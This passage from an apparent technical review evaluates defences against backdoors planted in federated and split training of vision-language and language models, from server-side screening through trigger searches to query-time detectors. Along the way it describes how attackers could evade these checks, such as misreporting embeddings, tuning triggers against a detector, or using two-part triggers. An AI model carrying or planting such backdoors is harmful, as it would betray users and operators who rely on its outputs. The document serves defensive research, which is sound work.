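| Multi-Krum | 76.2% / 92.8% | 77.4% / 93.3% | 59.2% / 81.8% | 64.8% / 83.4% |
| Added noise | 28.3% / 80.0% | 39.7% / 89.4% | 42.1% / 14.0% | 39.8% / 38.7% |
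| FoolsGold | 32.1% / 0.4% | 42.1% / 35.1% | 40.5% / 1.8% | 43.8% / 57.9% |
| Multi Metric | 67.3% / 99.9% | 76.8% / 6.2% | 55.8% / 53.1% | 66.4% / 2.1% |

Multi-Krum lowered the attack success rate by an average of only 0.6 points across all five datasets and both encoders, and on DTD with ViT the rate rose by 12 points. The malicious clients also train on clean pictures and share a trigger, so their prompts may lie closer to the centre than those of honest clients with different classes.

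FoolsGold looks much better if one reads only the ASR, which fell below 2% on three datasets with ResNet-50. But the clients tune a prompt in order to improve on the untuned model, so a useful defence has to preserve that improvement. With $A_0$ for the accuracy of the untuned model, $A$ for the accuracy with plain averaging and $A_d$ for the accuracy with the defence, the share of the improvement that survives is

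$$\frac{A_d-A_0}{A-A_0}$$

For FoolsGold with ResNet-50, this figure is about 33% on UCF101, 1% on DTD and −14% on EuroSAT, where accuracy fell from 37.5% before tuning to 32.1%. FoolsGold stopped the backdoor by preventing most of the learning.

Added noise was worse still on EuroSAT. Accuracy fell below that of the untuned model with both encoders, yet the ASR stayed at 80% or more. The backdoor may have survived noise that ruined performance on the ordinary task. Alternatively, the trigger may fool the frozen encoder without much help from the prompt, in which case no method of screening prompts would stop it.

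Multi Metric gave the best single results. With ViT it cut the ASR to between 2% and 6% on EuroSAT, DTD and Caltech101. It kept all of the improvement from tuning on EuroSAT and DTD, but on Caltech101 it lost 1.3 of the 2.3 points of accuracy that tuning had gained. With ViT the ASR remained 42.6% on UCF101 and 87.8% on Flowers, and with ResNet-50 it was above 50% on every dataset. An operator can't rely on a defence whose effectiveness depends this much on the choice of encoder.

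Zhang and colleagues didn't test FLAME or Khan's detector, the two best methods in the previous table, so it isn't known whether these methods would work against a shared trigger.

### A detector for poisoned pictures

SABRE-FL judges clients by their pictures instead of their prompts. It uses the fact that a noise trigger has to move a picture's embedding in order to change the answer. The server prepares the detector before training starts and then uses it in every round:

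1. The server takes a public dataset, Caltech101, and adds noise triggers to some of the pictures.
2. It runs the clean and altered pictures through CLIP's frozen image encoder and labels each 512-number embedding "clean" or "poisoned".
3. It trains a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to tell the two apart.
4. In each round, every client sends the embeddings of its training pictures along with its prompt.
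5. The server calculates the share of each client's embeddings that the detector flags, removes the m clients with the highest shares, and averages the other prompts.

The detector was over 90% accurate on five datasets it hadn't trained on. It can still rank clients well when it makes mistakes about individual pictures. If a client poisons a share q of its pictures, and the detector flags a share a of poisoned pictures and b of clean ones, the client's score is

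$$S=q\,a+(1-q)\,b$$

Suppose the server scores each client by averaging the scores of its pictures, and that poisoned pictures average 0.9 and clean ones 0.1. A client that poisons half its pictures then scores 0.5, and an honest client scores 0.1. If the attacker poisons only 5% of its pictures, its score falls to 0.14. An honest client with unusual pictures that average 0.15 would then rank above the attacker, and the server would remove the honest client instead.

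This may help explain why the detector fails when data are very uneven. Khan and colleagues varied how unevenly the classes were spread. On Aircraft, the detector cut the ASR to 0.1% in the most even setting, but in the two most uneven settings the ASR was 83.9% and 89.6%, about as high as with no defence. On Food101, it was 37.3% in the most uneven setting. They present these tests as further support for the detector's robustness, but the Aircraft results show that it is not robust on very uneven data, which federated training is meant to handle.

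The server also needs a good estimate, m, of how many clients are malicious. When it failed to remove four malicious clients, the attack success rate on DTD rose to 25.5%. Removing one or two honest clients along with the malicious ones barely reduced accuracy, so overestimating m is safer than underestimating it. However, the rule removes m clients in every round, even if none are malicious, and an excluded hospital might be the only one with examples of a rare disease.

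With 32 clients, the attack success rate under the defence was 24.7% on Aircraft and 14.1% on DTD. The Pets and DTD figures from this test are identical to those from the test in which the server deliberately left in two malicious clients, so the 32-client results may come from that setup and not from the filter's normal operation.

### Can the server trust the embeddings?

The most serious weakness is that the detector never examines the prompt, and nothing in the protocol links the prompt to the embeddings a client sends. A malicious client could train its prompt on poisoned pictures and send the embeddings of clean ones. The server would then accept the poisoned prompt because the embeddings look ordinary.

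An attacker that reports its embeddings truthfully might still evade the detector. It could use a different kind of trigger, such as the visible patch of Zhai and colleagues, since the detector has learned to recognise only noise. It could also train its own version of the detector on public data and adjust its trigger until the detector no longer flagged it. The published tests cover neither case. The low ASRs show that the detector catches the attack it was built for, but not that it stops backdoors in federated prompts.

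Sharing the embeddings also reduces the clients' privacy somewhat. Khan and colleagues argue that a frozen encoder keeps little detail about individual pictures, which makes them hard to reconstruct. But the server can learn what a picture shows without reconstructing it, by using CLIP's public text encoder to compare the picture's embedding with any list of names. Ordinary users classify pictures with CLIP in the same way. With a medical version of CLIP, the names could be diagnoses.

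### Using CLIP to clean another model

*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CLIP-Fed, a defence that uses CLIP to help protect an ordinary image classifier. The results therefore aren't evidence about backdoors in CLIP itself.

The server first groups the clients' models by similarity and keeps a group containing at least half of them. It averages the models in this group, then retrains the result on pictures that a multimodal language model has generated from descriptions, such as a frog partly hidden by leaves. Retraining moves the classifier's features towards CLIP's embeddings for the same class, and then its predictions towards CLIP's. A patch that CLIP ignores should therefore lose its influence on the classifier.

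With 100 clients on CIFAR-10, CLIP-Fed lowered the ASR of a simple patch from 96.1% to 2.8%, and the ASR of a trigger split among clients from 91.7% to 1.9%. FLAME did nearly as well, at 3.6% and 4.2%, but its accuracy was about ten points lower. Part of that accuracy gap probably comes from what the classifier learns from CLIP, since CLIP-Fed was also more accurate than plain averaging.

The advantage over other defences grew with the number of attackers. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, the ASRs against the simple patch were:

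| Malicious clients | FLTrust | FoolsGold | FedCPA | FLAME | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.9% | 44.0% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 67.4% | 74.9% | 90.2% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 96.5% | 10.6% | 4.9% |

FLTrust scores clients using a small clean dataset on the server, and FedCPA compares clients' most important parameters. FedCPA was as good as any other method when 20% of clients were malicious, but almost useless at 30%. A defence can fail this suddenly when attackers pass some threshold, so a test with one share of malicious clients is weak evidence of how the defence will perform against a slightly larger share.

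The same method would be harder to apply to federated prompts. Attackers optimise the noise triggers to fool CLIP's frozen image encoder, so CLIP might also give the attacker's answer if it were the teacher. The server would need a teacher that the trigger doesn't fool, but attackers often design triggers on public models.

For larger models that generate text, the evidence comes from text-only experiments by Zhao, Hu and Liu, in which every defence failed once most clients had poisoned data. That limit is hard to avoid for any method that assumes most clients are honest.

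### Rolling a split model back

In split training, clients often take turns, so the server can't compare updates that start from the same model. A poisoned turn also contaminates every later one. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by going back to an earlier version of the model. It is designed for U-shaped training, where the server holds only the middle layers.

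With N clients, the server stores its layers after each of the last N turns. Let $B_t$ be the version after turn t. The server first takes the change made in that turn and extracts its low-frequency part, meaning its broad pattern across the weights without the fine detail:

$$S_t=\mathrm{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t-B_{t-1})$$

The server then adds up the distances from $S_t$ to the N/2 + 1 nearest of the other changes. A large total suggests that the client was teaching the model something the other clients weren't. A second score, which Rieger and colleagues call rotational distance, is meant to measure changes in the direction of the weights. The server accepts a version only if it is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both scores. If the latest version fails, the server goes back to the most recent one that passes, and the next client continues training from that version with the matching client layers.

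The tests used image classifiers and, by default, ten clients, two of them malicious:

| Dataset and trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, SafeSplit | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cars in front of stripes | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, coloured rectangle | 100% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
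| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), rectangle | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence and trained their models to score low on one of the two measures. The attack success rate was still 0%, even when the attackers knew the server's layers, which they normally wouldn't.

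With ten stored versions, the ranking lets six pass each test. At most six can pass both, so the server rejects at least four at every check, even if every client is honest. Clients aren't banned, but an honest client whose turn fails loses that turn's work. This may account for some of the accuracy lost in the first row.

A second concern is that the server in SafeSplit examines only its own layers. The clients' layers contained at most 1.3% of the parameters in these tests, but about 17% in Syfullah and Khalil's medical visual question answering (VQA) system. An attacker there would have a much larger unchecked share of the model in which to plant a backdoor.

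### Making clients prove that they ran the check

*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) moves the check to the clients, which hold the layers that the server can't see. To prevent a malicious client from skipping the check, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data used.

Each client receives several saved versions of the client layers, with a pointer to the most trustworthy one. It trains from that version and adds the result to the list. It then gives every version a risk score based on the frequency pattern of its weights, deletes the riskiest, and moves the pointer to the safest. The client must also prove to the server that it followed these steps, so a malicious client has to score its own poisoned model correctly or be detected when the proof fails.

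Sheybani and colleagues report an attack success rate below 6% and less than ten seconds of extra computation for a million client-side parameters. The client in the medical VQA system has 38.8 million parameters, so if the time grows in proportion, the proof could take up to six and a half minutes per turn. That delay might be acceptable for hospitals but not for phones.

The proof guarantees only that the client ran the check. If a backdoor doesn't show up in the frequency pattern, the client can produce a valid proof that its poisoned layers passed.

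### Filtering embeddings in vertical training

In vertical training, *SecureSplit* filters the joined embeddings, removing suspicious records instead of whole clients. It compresses each embedding to two numbers in a way that keeps similar records close together, then expands it again with a formula that exaggerates differences. The server finds the median of the results and the radius R that contains half of them. It enlarges the radius to

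$$R_{\text{adp}}=\Big(1+\frac{1}{\alpha+\sigma}\Big)R$$

and trains only on records inside it. Here σ is the variance of the embeddings and α is a constant, set to 1.5. When the embeddings vary little, the radius grows by up to two thirds and the server keeps more records. When they vary a lot, which may be a sign of poisoning, it grows less.

The main tests used four clients, one of them malicious, with 1% of the embeddings poisoned. Across five attacks and four image datasets, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 2% and 9%. VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10, for example, fell from 76% to 6%, with no loss of accuracy. With three malicious clients out of eight, the ASR was between 4% and 14%.

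One of the five attackers knew the defence and searched for the strongest trigger that would stay inside the radius. Its ASR was at most 8% in the main tests and 14% with three malicious clients, but it adjusted only the trigger's strength. The newer attacks that Li and colleagues describe train the client to produce statistically normal embeddings. They are a harder test, and the filter hasn't yet been evaluated against them.

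*SecureSplit* also adapts its filter to U-shaped training and compares it with SafeSplit, using what it describes as SafeSplit's own configuration and attack. In this comparison, SafeSplit's ASR is 32% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on MNIST, while the new filter's is 4% and 5%. In the original SafeSplit study, Rieger and colleagues reported ASRs of at most 0.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on MNIST.

Each set of results favours the method its own researchers designed. Researchers usually tune their own method carefully and run a rival's with default settings, and this, together with small differences in set-up, could explain the conflicting results. Until an independent group tests the two methods together, operators should treat SafeSplit's strength as unsettled and its newer rival's as supported by only one study.

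### Comparing workers in a pipeline

The verifier nodes in *SENTINEL* compare workers that run the same stage of a pipeline, which should catch a worker that sends zeros or random numbers. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues added in small steps would be harder to catch, because the malicious worker's outputs on ordinary training text may hardly differ from an honest worker's. Comparing weights over a long period looks more promising, because the small changes add up, but it requires an honest copy of the same stage, trained on the same data, and workers willing to reveal their weights.

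### The conflict with secure aggregation

Most of the federated defences above need access to each client's update. Many operators would prefer to hide individual updates from the server, because updates can reveal private data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates.

In a simplified example, clients A, B and C have updates of 5, −1 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 40, A and C choose 17, and B and C choose 9, the clients send

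$$5+40+17=62,\qquad -1-40+9=-32,\qquad 2-17-9=-24$$

The sum is 6, the same as for the real updates, but the server can't learn anything useful about a client from that client's number. It therefore can't take a median of the real updates, measure distances between them or notice that one is strange, so malicious clients are hidden along with honest ones.

One compromise is to put clients into groups and reveal only the sum of each group's updates, so that the server can screen the groups. But a few attackers can contaminate many groups. If 20 clients, five of them malicious, are split at random into five groups of four, at least three of the groups will contain an attacker about 96% of the time. Groups of two would always leave at least half of the groups clean, but each client's update would then be combined with only one other, which gives it less privacy.

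Clients could also prove that their hidden updates obey a rule. Sheybani and colleagues showed with their system that such proofs are practical for some checks in split training. In federated training, the easiest rule to prove would be a limit on the update's size, but this is norm bounding, which did little against the attacks on prompts.

A server can also try to clean the averaged model without seeing individual updates. The second half of CLIP-Fed works this way, since it needs only the averaged model and the generated images. Gai and colleagues tested the defence without each of its two cleaning steps, but not without the grouping step before them, so it isn't clear how well cleaning would work alone.

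The conflict between privacy and screening is milder in split training. The server already holds the layers that SafeSplit inspects, and in vertical training it already receives the embeddings, so these checks reveal nothing new to it. The operator of a federated run has to decide whether a curious server or a malicious client is the greater concern. If the clients are a few hospitals that trust the server under contract, letting it see and screen their updates may be the better choice. With thousands of anonymous phones, both risks are serious, and none of these defences handles both well.

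### What each defence needs

| Defence | Form of training | What the server must see | What has to be true for it to work | Compatible with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | Federated | Every update | Most clients are honest and have similar data; the trimmed mean also needs an estimate of the number of attackers | No |
| Norm bounding | Federated | The size of every update | The attack relies on large updates | Only if clients prove the size |
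| Multi-Krum | Federated | Every update | Honest updates lie closer together than malicious ones | No |
| FoolsGold | Federated | Every client's updates | Malicious updates resemble one another more than honest ones do | No |
| Added noise | Federated | Nothing extra if the server adds noise to the average | The noise harms the backdoor more than the task | Yes |
| FLAME | Federated | Every update | Most clients are honest and form one group | No |
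| Multi Metric | Federated | Every update | Malicious updates have an unusual size or direction | No |
| SABRE-FL | Federated prompts | Every prompt and the embeddings of every client's pictures | Clients report embeddings truthfully; the trigger is noise; the server can estimate the number of attackers | No |
| CLIP-Fed | Federated image classifier | Every update for grouping; only the average for cleaning | Most clients are honest; the trigger doesn't fool CLIP | Only the cleaning |
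| SafeSplit | U-shaped split, clients in turn | Its own layers after every turn | Fewer than half of the clients are malicious; the backdoor changes the server's layers | Not applicable |
| ZORRO | U-shaped split, clients in turn | Proofs, but not the client layers | The backdoor shows up in the frequency pattern of the client layers | Not applicable |
| *SecureSplit* | Vertical; also adapted to U-shaped | Embeddings, which it already receives | Most training records are clean; poisoned embeddings look unusual | Not applicable |
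| *SENTINEL* | Pipeline | Traffic between stages | Several workers run each stage; tampering changes their ordinary outputs | Not applicable |

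## Checking the finished model for a backdoor

Screening can miss a backdoor, and some forms of training leave the server little to screen. Operators can still test the finished model before they rely on it. The tester doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's chosen answer. The model may not have a backdoor at all, so a useful test must also avoid false alarms.

### Traces in the weights

The quickest test uses only the model's weights. A backdoor that works on any input makes the model classify a very wide range of inputs as the target class. This generally leaves unusually large positive weights in the part of the final layer that scores that class, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

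Walmer and colleagues looked for such traces in TrojVQA, their collection of visual question answering (VQA) models. They counted how many final-layer weights fell into each size range, then trained simple classifiers to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these counts. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

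| Trigger | Attack success rate (ASR) | AUC of the weight test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 58.6% | 0.53 |
| Word and plain patch | 77.2% | 0.54 |
| Optimised patch | 89.0% | 0.58 |
| Word and optimised patch | 91.8% | 0.60 |
| Word | 100% | 0.61 |

The test did barely better than chance for any trigger. Adding a word to a patch didn't make the test less accurate, so the second part of the trigger didn't help the attacker avoid detection here. Walmer and colleagues note that the AUC rises with the attack success rate, which suggests that stronger backdoors are easier to detect, but the differences are small compared with the variation between repeated tests.

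The result may be poor because the counts combine the weights for more than a thousand possible answers, so a change to one answer's weights barely shows. Reese and colleagues describe a test that adds up the weights for each class separately and looks for an outlier. Nobody seems to have reported how well this test works on TrojVQA.

Weight tests also need a reference collection of clean and backdoored models, which takes a lot of compute to build for a large model. Building one for a federated prompt would take much less, since a tester could train hundreds of small prompts on the same frozen encoders. But it is not yet known whether poisoned prompts differ from clean ones in any consistent way.

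### Searching for a trigger

Another approach is to look for an input change that behaves like a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the best-known version for image classifiers. For each class t, the tester searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean pictures to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\big(F((1-m)\,x_i+m\,p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

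Here F is the model, $x_i$ is a clean picture, p is the pattern, and the mask m sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The last term penalises large masks. In a model without a backdoor, every class should need a fairly large patch. A backdoor provides a shortcut to one class, so that class should need a much smaller patch.

The tester then compares the sizes. With s for the mask sizes and MAD for their median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), the anomaly index is

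$$A=\frac{|s_{\min}-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

Suppose the smallest patches for five classes cover 30, 90, 95, 100 and 105 pixels. The median is 95 and the MAD is 5, so the index is 65/(1.4826 × 5), or about 8.8. The usual threshold is 2. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a model above it as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but this can't be right in general. If the sizes in a model without a backdoor were independent and followed a normal curve, about 2% of classes would fall that far below the median by chance. Such a model with 100 classes would cross the threshold about nine times in ten.

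This search fails on a two-part trigger if the attacker trained the model with counterexamples, because neither part activates the backdoor by itself. Searching over pictures alone or words alone therefore finds nothing.

*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) measured how two-part triggers affect backdoor detection on TrojVQA. TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, had an AUC of 0.98 or more for patch-only backdoors but 0.48 for two-part backdoors. The AUC of DBS, which searches for trigger words, fell from 0.89 for word-only backdoors to 0.48 for two-part ones. Neural Cleanse is a less useful comparison because its AUC was only 0.59 to 0.71 even for patch-only backdoors.

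Searches for the trigger word did no better than chance on TrojVQA backdoors with plain patches, even though the word alone activated the average backdoor on roughly a fifth of questions. These searches minimise the average loss over many questions, and a word that works on one question in five leaves that average high. A backdoor can therefore pass this test even if the word alone activates it often enough for users to notice.

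### Searching for both parts together

TIJO, the method that Sur and colleagues propose, searches for the word and the visual part at the same time. The visual search doesn't use pixels, because the object detector often drops a patch and leaves the search with no useful gradient. Sur and colleagues search instead for a signal in the features that the detector passes to the VQA model. The test works as follows:

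1. Choose a possible answer, y, and take a small set of clean pictures and questions.
2. Put a placeholder word, w, at the start of every question and add the same random vector, f, to the features of all 36 picture regions.
3. Measure the loss for answer y, adjust f to reduce it, and swap w for the vocabulary word that promises the largest further reduction.
4. Repeat step 3 up to 15 times and record the loss.
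5. Do the same for every answer the model can give, and keep the lowest loss.
6. Feed that loss to a classifier trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored.

With D for the detector, M for the VQA model and $q_i$ for a question, steps 2 to 4 look for

$$\min_{w,\,f}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\big(M([w,q_i],\,D(x_i)+f),\,y\big)$$

Words are discrete, so the search can't adjust them gradually. It estimates the effect of replacing w with another word w′ from their embeddings, e:

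$$\Delta L\approx\big[e(w')-e(w)\big]^{\top}\nabla_{e(w)}L$$

This ranks the whole vocabulary without running the model once per word. If the model has a backdoor and y is the attacker's answer, the loss should fall almost to zero. The table gives the AUC for each type of trigger.

| Trigger | Weight test | TABOR (image search) | DBS (word search) | TIJO, word only | TIJO, image only | TIJO, both |
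|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.61 | – | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch | 0.53 | 0.98 | – | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch | 0.58 | 0.99 | – | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and plain patch | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Word and optimised patch | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| All two-part triggers | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Sur and colleagues summarise the results on two-part backdoors as 0.6 for the weight test and 0.92 for the joint search. The joint search also works well on one-part triggers, so the tester doesn't have to guess which kind the attacker used. Optimised patches give the attacker the most reliable backdoor and are also harder to detect.

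When Sur and colleagues added the signal only to the region that the detector ranked highest, instead of to all 36 regions, the AUC for two-part triggers fell from 0.92 to 0.72.

### How far to trust a positive result

Even with an AUC of 0.92, the classifier makes many mistakes. At the best threshold, it correctly classified 85.6% of the two-part and clean models. If it errs equally often on both kinds and one model in 100 has a backdoor, then out of 10,000 models it would flag about 86 with a backdoor and 1,426 without one. A positive result would therefore justify further investigation but would not prove an attack.

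Some of the false alarms come from natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model has learned by itself. Sur and colleagues found clean models with a loss close to zero, especially among the BAN designs and the efficient version of BUTD. They also tried judging models by how often the reconstructed trigger changed the answer, but for two-part triggers this had an AUC of only 0.53. This was because the search could also find signals that changed clean models' answers, so finding a trigger that works doesn't show that anybody planted it.

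The reconstructed word is better evidence than the visual part of the trigger, which is harder to confirm. The word matched the attacker's in 76% of cases with a two-part trigger, and some of the misses were close, such as "horrifying" for "terrifying". Sur and colleagues also tried to turn the feature signals back into patches, but most of the patches hardly ever activated the backdoor.

The method may also work less well on a real training run, for two reasons. The main classifier learned from 320 TrojVQA models, and few operators have hundreds of comparable models to learn from. The search also looks for one trigger word at the start of the question, which is where TrojVQA's attackers put it. Several researchers worked on both projects. Sur and colleagues leave the case of attackers who know about the test to future work.

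### The TrojAI programme's assessment

Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, particularly as models grew. It performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. The rounds they list cover image, text, game-playing and cybersecurity models but no vision-language models, so TIJO hasn't had the blind test that the competition entries faced.

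Detectors have been found to be sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and to fail often on kinds of data they weren't built for. Trigger reconstruction works best when the trigger is small and consistent, and works less well when several triggers lead to the same answer.

For shared training, the most important result is that detectors can do much worse on weak backdoors. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then tested them on 12 backdoored models whose triggers worked less often, and the worst detector fell to roughly random guessing. In an earlier round with text question-answering models, scores dropped much less, with a median drop below 0.05. Averaging with honest clients can leave a backdoor that works only some of the time. Such a backdoor is still dangerous, and it may be harder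 to find than the ones researchers usually use to test detectors.

### When there is no list of answers

TIJO tries every answer the model can give, which is feasible for a VQA model that picks from a fixed list of answers. A model that writes its own answers has too many possible answers to try. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 2 × 10²² possible five-word answers.

Reese and colleagues describe a way around this called BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target sentence rather than the trigger. In a backdoored language model, the words of that sentence are strongly tied to one another. If the tester adds its first word after ordinary prompts, the model tends to continue with the rest, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries each vocabulary token as the first word, follows the most probable continuations, and flags the model if one sentence remains highly probable across the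 prompts.

On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted trigger searches. Some of the backdoors needed two text triggers, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. BAIT doesn't have to find either trigger, so it should in principle also work when one part of the trigger is in a picture. Nobody seems to have tested this on a vision-language model.

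BAIT works only if the attacker chose a fixed sentence for the model to output. It could plausibly find a backdoor that adds an advertisement or always gives the same refusal. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, like the one planted from the middle of a pipeline, has no such sentence for BAIT to find. Reese and colleagues remain pessimistic about large language models in general, because attackers can use abstract ideas or the course of a conversation as triggers.

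### Watching the queries

Operators can also check each query as it arrives. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming picture with N other pictures and measure how uncertain the model's predictions become:

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

Here $p_{n,i}$ is the probability of class i for the nth blend. Blending an ordinary picture of an 8 with other digits gives varied and uncertain predictions. If the 8 has the trigger, the model keeps predicting the attacker's digit, and H stays low. In the original tests on image classifiers, a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of clean pictures missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

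When a trigger combines a patch in the picture with a word in the question, the test result depends largely on which input the tester disturbs. If the tester changes only the picture, the trigger word remains, and the backdoor keeps working as long as the patch is visible through the blend. If the tester also replaces words in the question, this may remove the trigger word, which switches off the backdoor and makes the query look clean.

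Sur and colleagues tested STRIP-ViTA, an extension that disturbs both the image and the question, on two-part TrojVQA backdoors. Even with a 10% false alarm rate on clean queries, it missed 77% of triggered queries when 70% of the words were replaced, 65% when half were replaced and 67% when 30% were replaced. Replacing fewer words should preserve the trigger more often, but clean questions also keep their usual answers more often, which makes clean and triggered queries harder to tell apart.

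*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a newer method for models that write their answers. The method replaces every token of the question with a random one and keeps the picture. A clean model should then change its answer and become less certain, but a model responding to an image trigger gives much the same answer with much the same confidence. The method flags a query if the two answers share a long enough phrase and the average uncertainty hardly changes.

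On LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, it reduced the ASR of two image triggers from between 91% and 100% to at most 0.3%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It needs no clean data and only one extra answer per query, but the tester must see the model's token probabilities as well as its text. False alarms might be more common in other uses. For example, a medical model that rightly refuses to read a blurred scan, whatever the question, could appear to have a backdoor.

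In theory, a trigger with a text part should defeat this method. Replacing every token removes the trigger word, so a backdoor that needs both parts would stop working and the answer would change as it does for a clean query. Rong and colleagues tested a trigger that combined an image pattern with the word "banana", and the method cut the ASR from 32.0% to 4.5% for one pattern and from 21.8% to 0.7% for the other. But if the method still recognised the attack after "banana" was removed, the image part was probably enough to activate the backdoor by itself. They don't report the ASR for either part alone, and the undefended attack was unusually weak, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a properly trained two-part backdoor.

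A tester could instead make several versions of a question, each with a random half of its words replaced. The trigger word would remain in about half of the versions, and a rare answer such as "wallet" would recur even though the questions made no sense. Looking for a repeated rare answer might work better than averaging the uncertainty, but this is untested.

### Two tests that missed a poisoned prompt

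Zhang and colleagues ran both Neural Cleanse and STRIP on their federated prompt attack, BadPromptFL. On the texture dataset DTD, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices of 1.58 for ResNet-50 and 1.08 for ViT. On the satellite dataset EuroSAT, it gave 1.45 for ResNet-50 and 1.71 for ViT. All four are below the threshold of 2, so it missed every backdoor. The trigger was entirely in the image, so a two-part trigger can't explain these misses.

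The type of trigger probably explains the result, since Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch and BadPromptFL spreads faint noise across the whole image. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) noted that this kind of search becomes less effective as triggers get larger.

STRIP also failed, since its uncertainty scores for clean and triggered pictures largely overlapped. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to triggers crafted to imitate the scores of clean pictures, but nothing in their training objective would produce such triggers. A more likely explanation is that STRIP's blending weakens the trigger noise. An equal blend of two pictures halves a change of 8/255 to 4/255 and adds the other picture's content.

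### After a backdoor turns up

After finding a backdoor, a tester still has to remove it. A tester who has reconstructed the trigger can retrain the model to ignore it, but this works much less well if the reconstruction differs from the real trigger. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Zhang and colleagues tried a pruning method called CLP on their poisoned models, and the ASR fell only when clean accuracy fell too. Discarding a poisoned prompt and training another without the suspected clients may take less work than trying to repair it. Starting again with a large split model could take far more work.

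### Who can run the tests

A federated run is the easiest to test because the server and every client can have the complete model, but getting enough data for the test is difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse 500 pictures, and they point out that a federated server has no access to client data and that each client has only a few pictures per class. With six per class, a client would have at most 282 pictures for DTD's 47 classes and 60 for EuroSAT's ten. Public pictures may be enough for ordinary objects. For medical scans, several clients could run the test on their own data and compare results, since a single tester might be the attacker.

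In split training, the test has to reach layers that the tester doesn't hold. TIJO's search might work here, because it changes the features passed between two parts of a model and uses the gradients that come back. In a U-shaped split, a client could run a similar search through the ordinary training messages, with all the weights frozen. With 500 possible answers and 15 steps for each, the search would take 7,500 rounds of messages for every batch of examples.

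This test could reveal a backdoor planted by another client, but it can't show that the server's layers are clean, because a malicious server could recognise the test and use clean layers until it ended. Testing the server requires someone else to obtain its weights. The arrangements below are inferred from how each form of training works, and nobody has tried them on a vision-language model.

| Form of training | Who could run a trigger search | What the others must agree to | Main gap |
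|---|---|---|---|
| Federated weights or prompts | The server or any client | Clean data, or tests at several clients | Parts that clients keep private |
| Split, labels at the server | The third party that stores both halves | Handing over the final weights and some clean data | Changes made after the test |
| U-shaped split | A client, through the server; or an auditor with all the pieces | Frozen layers and true gradients; or handing over all weights | A client can't check the server |
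| Vertical | The active party, which has the top layers and receives every embedding | Embeddings for an agreed set of clean records | A malicious active party |
| Pipeline | An auditor with every stage | Handing over the weights of every stage | Changes made after the test |

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated testing team or certification body examine AI models before critical use. For a split model, the participants would need to agree to this before training starts, because a party that holds a valuable or poisoned piece of the model has good reason to refuse afterwards. The agreement should require each party to give its final weights to the auditor in confidence and to supply clean examples from its own site. The parties should also agree to pay for some reference models trained without the suspected party, since the auditor otherwise cannot tell a planted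 backdoor from a natural trojan.

The tested weights also have to be the ones in use, and participants can't be sure of this if the server keeps running its own layers. The simplest remedy is for the auditor, or a party everyone trusts, to run the model from the tested copy and repeat the tests after every update.
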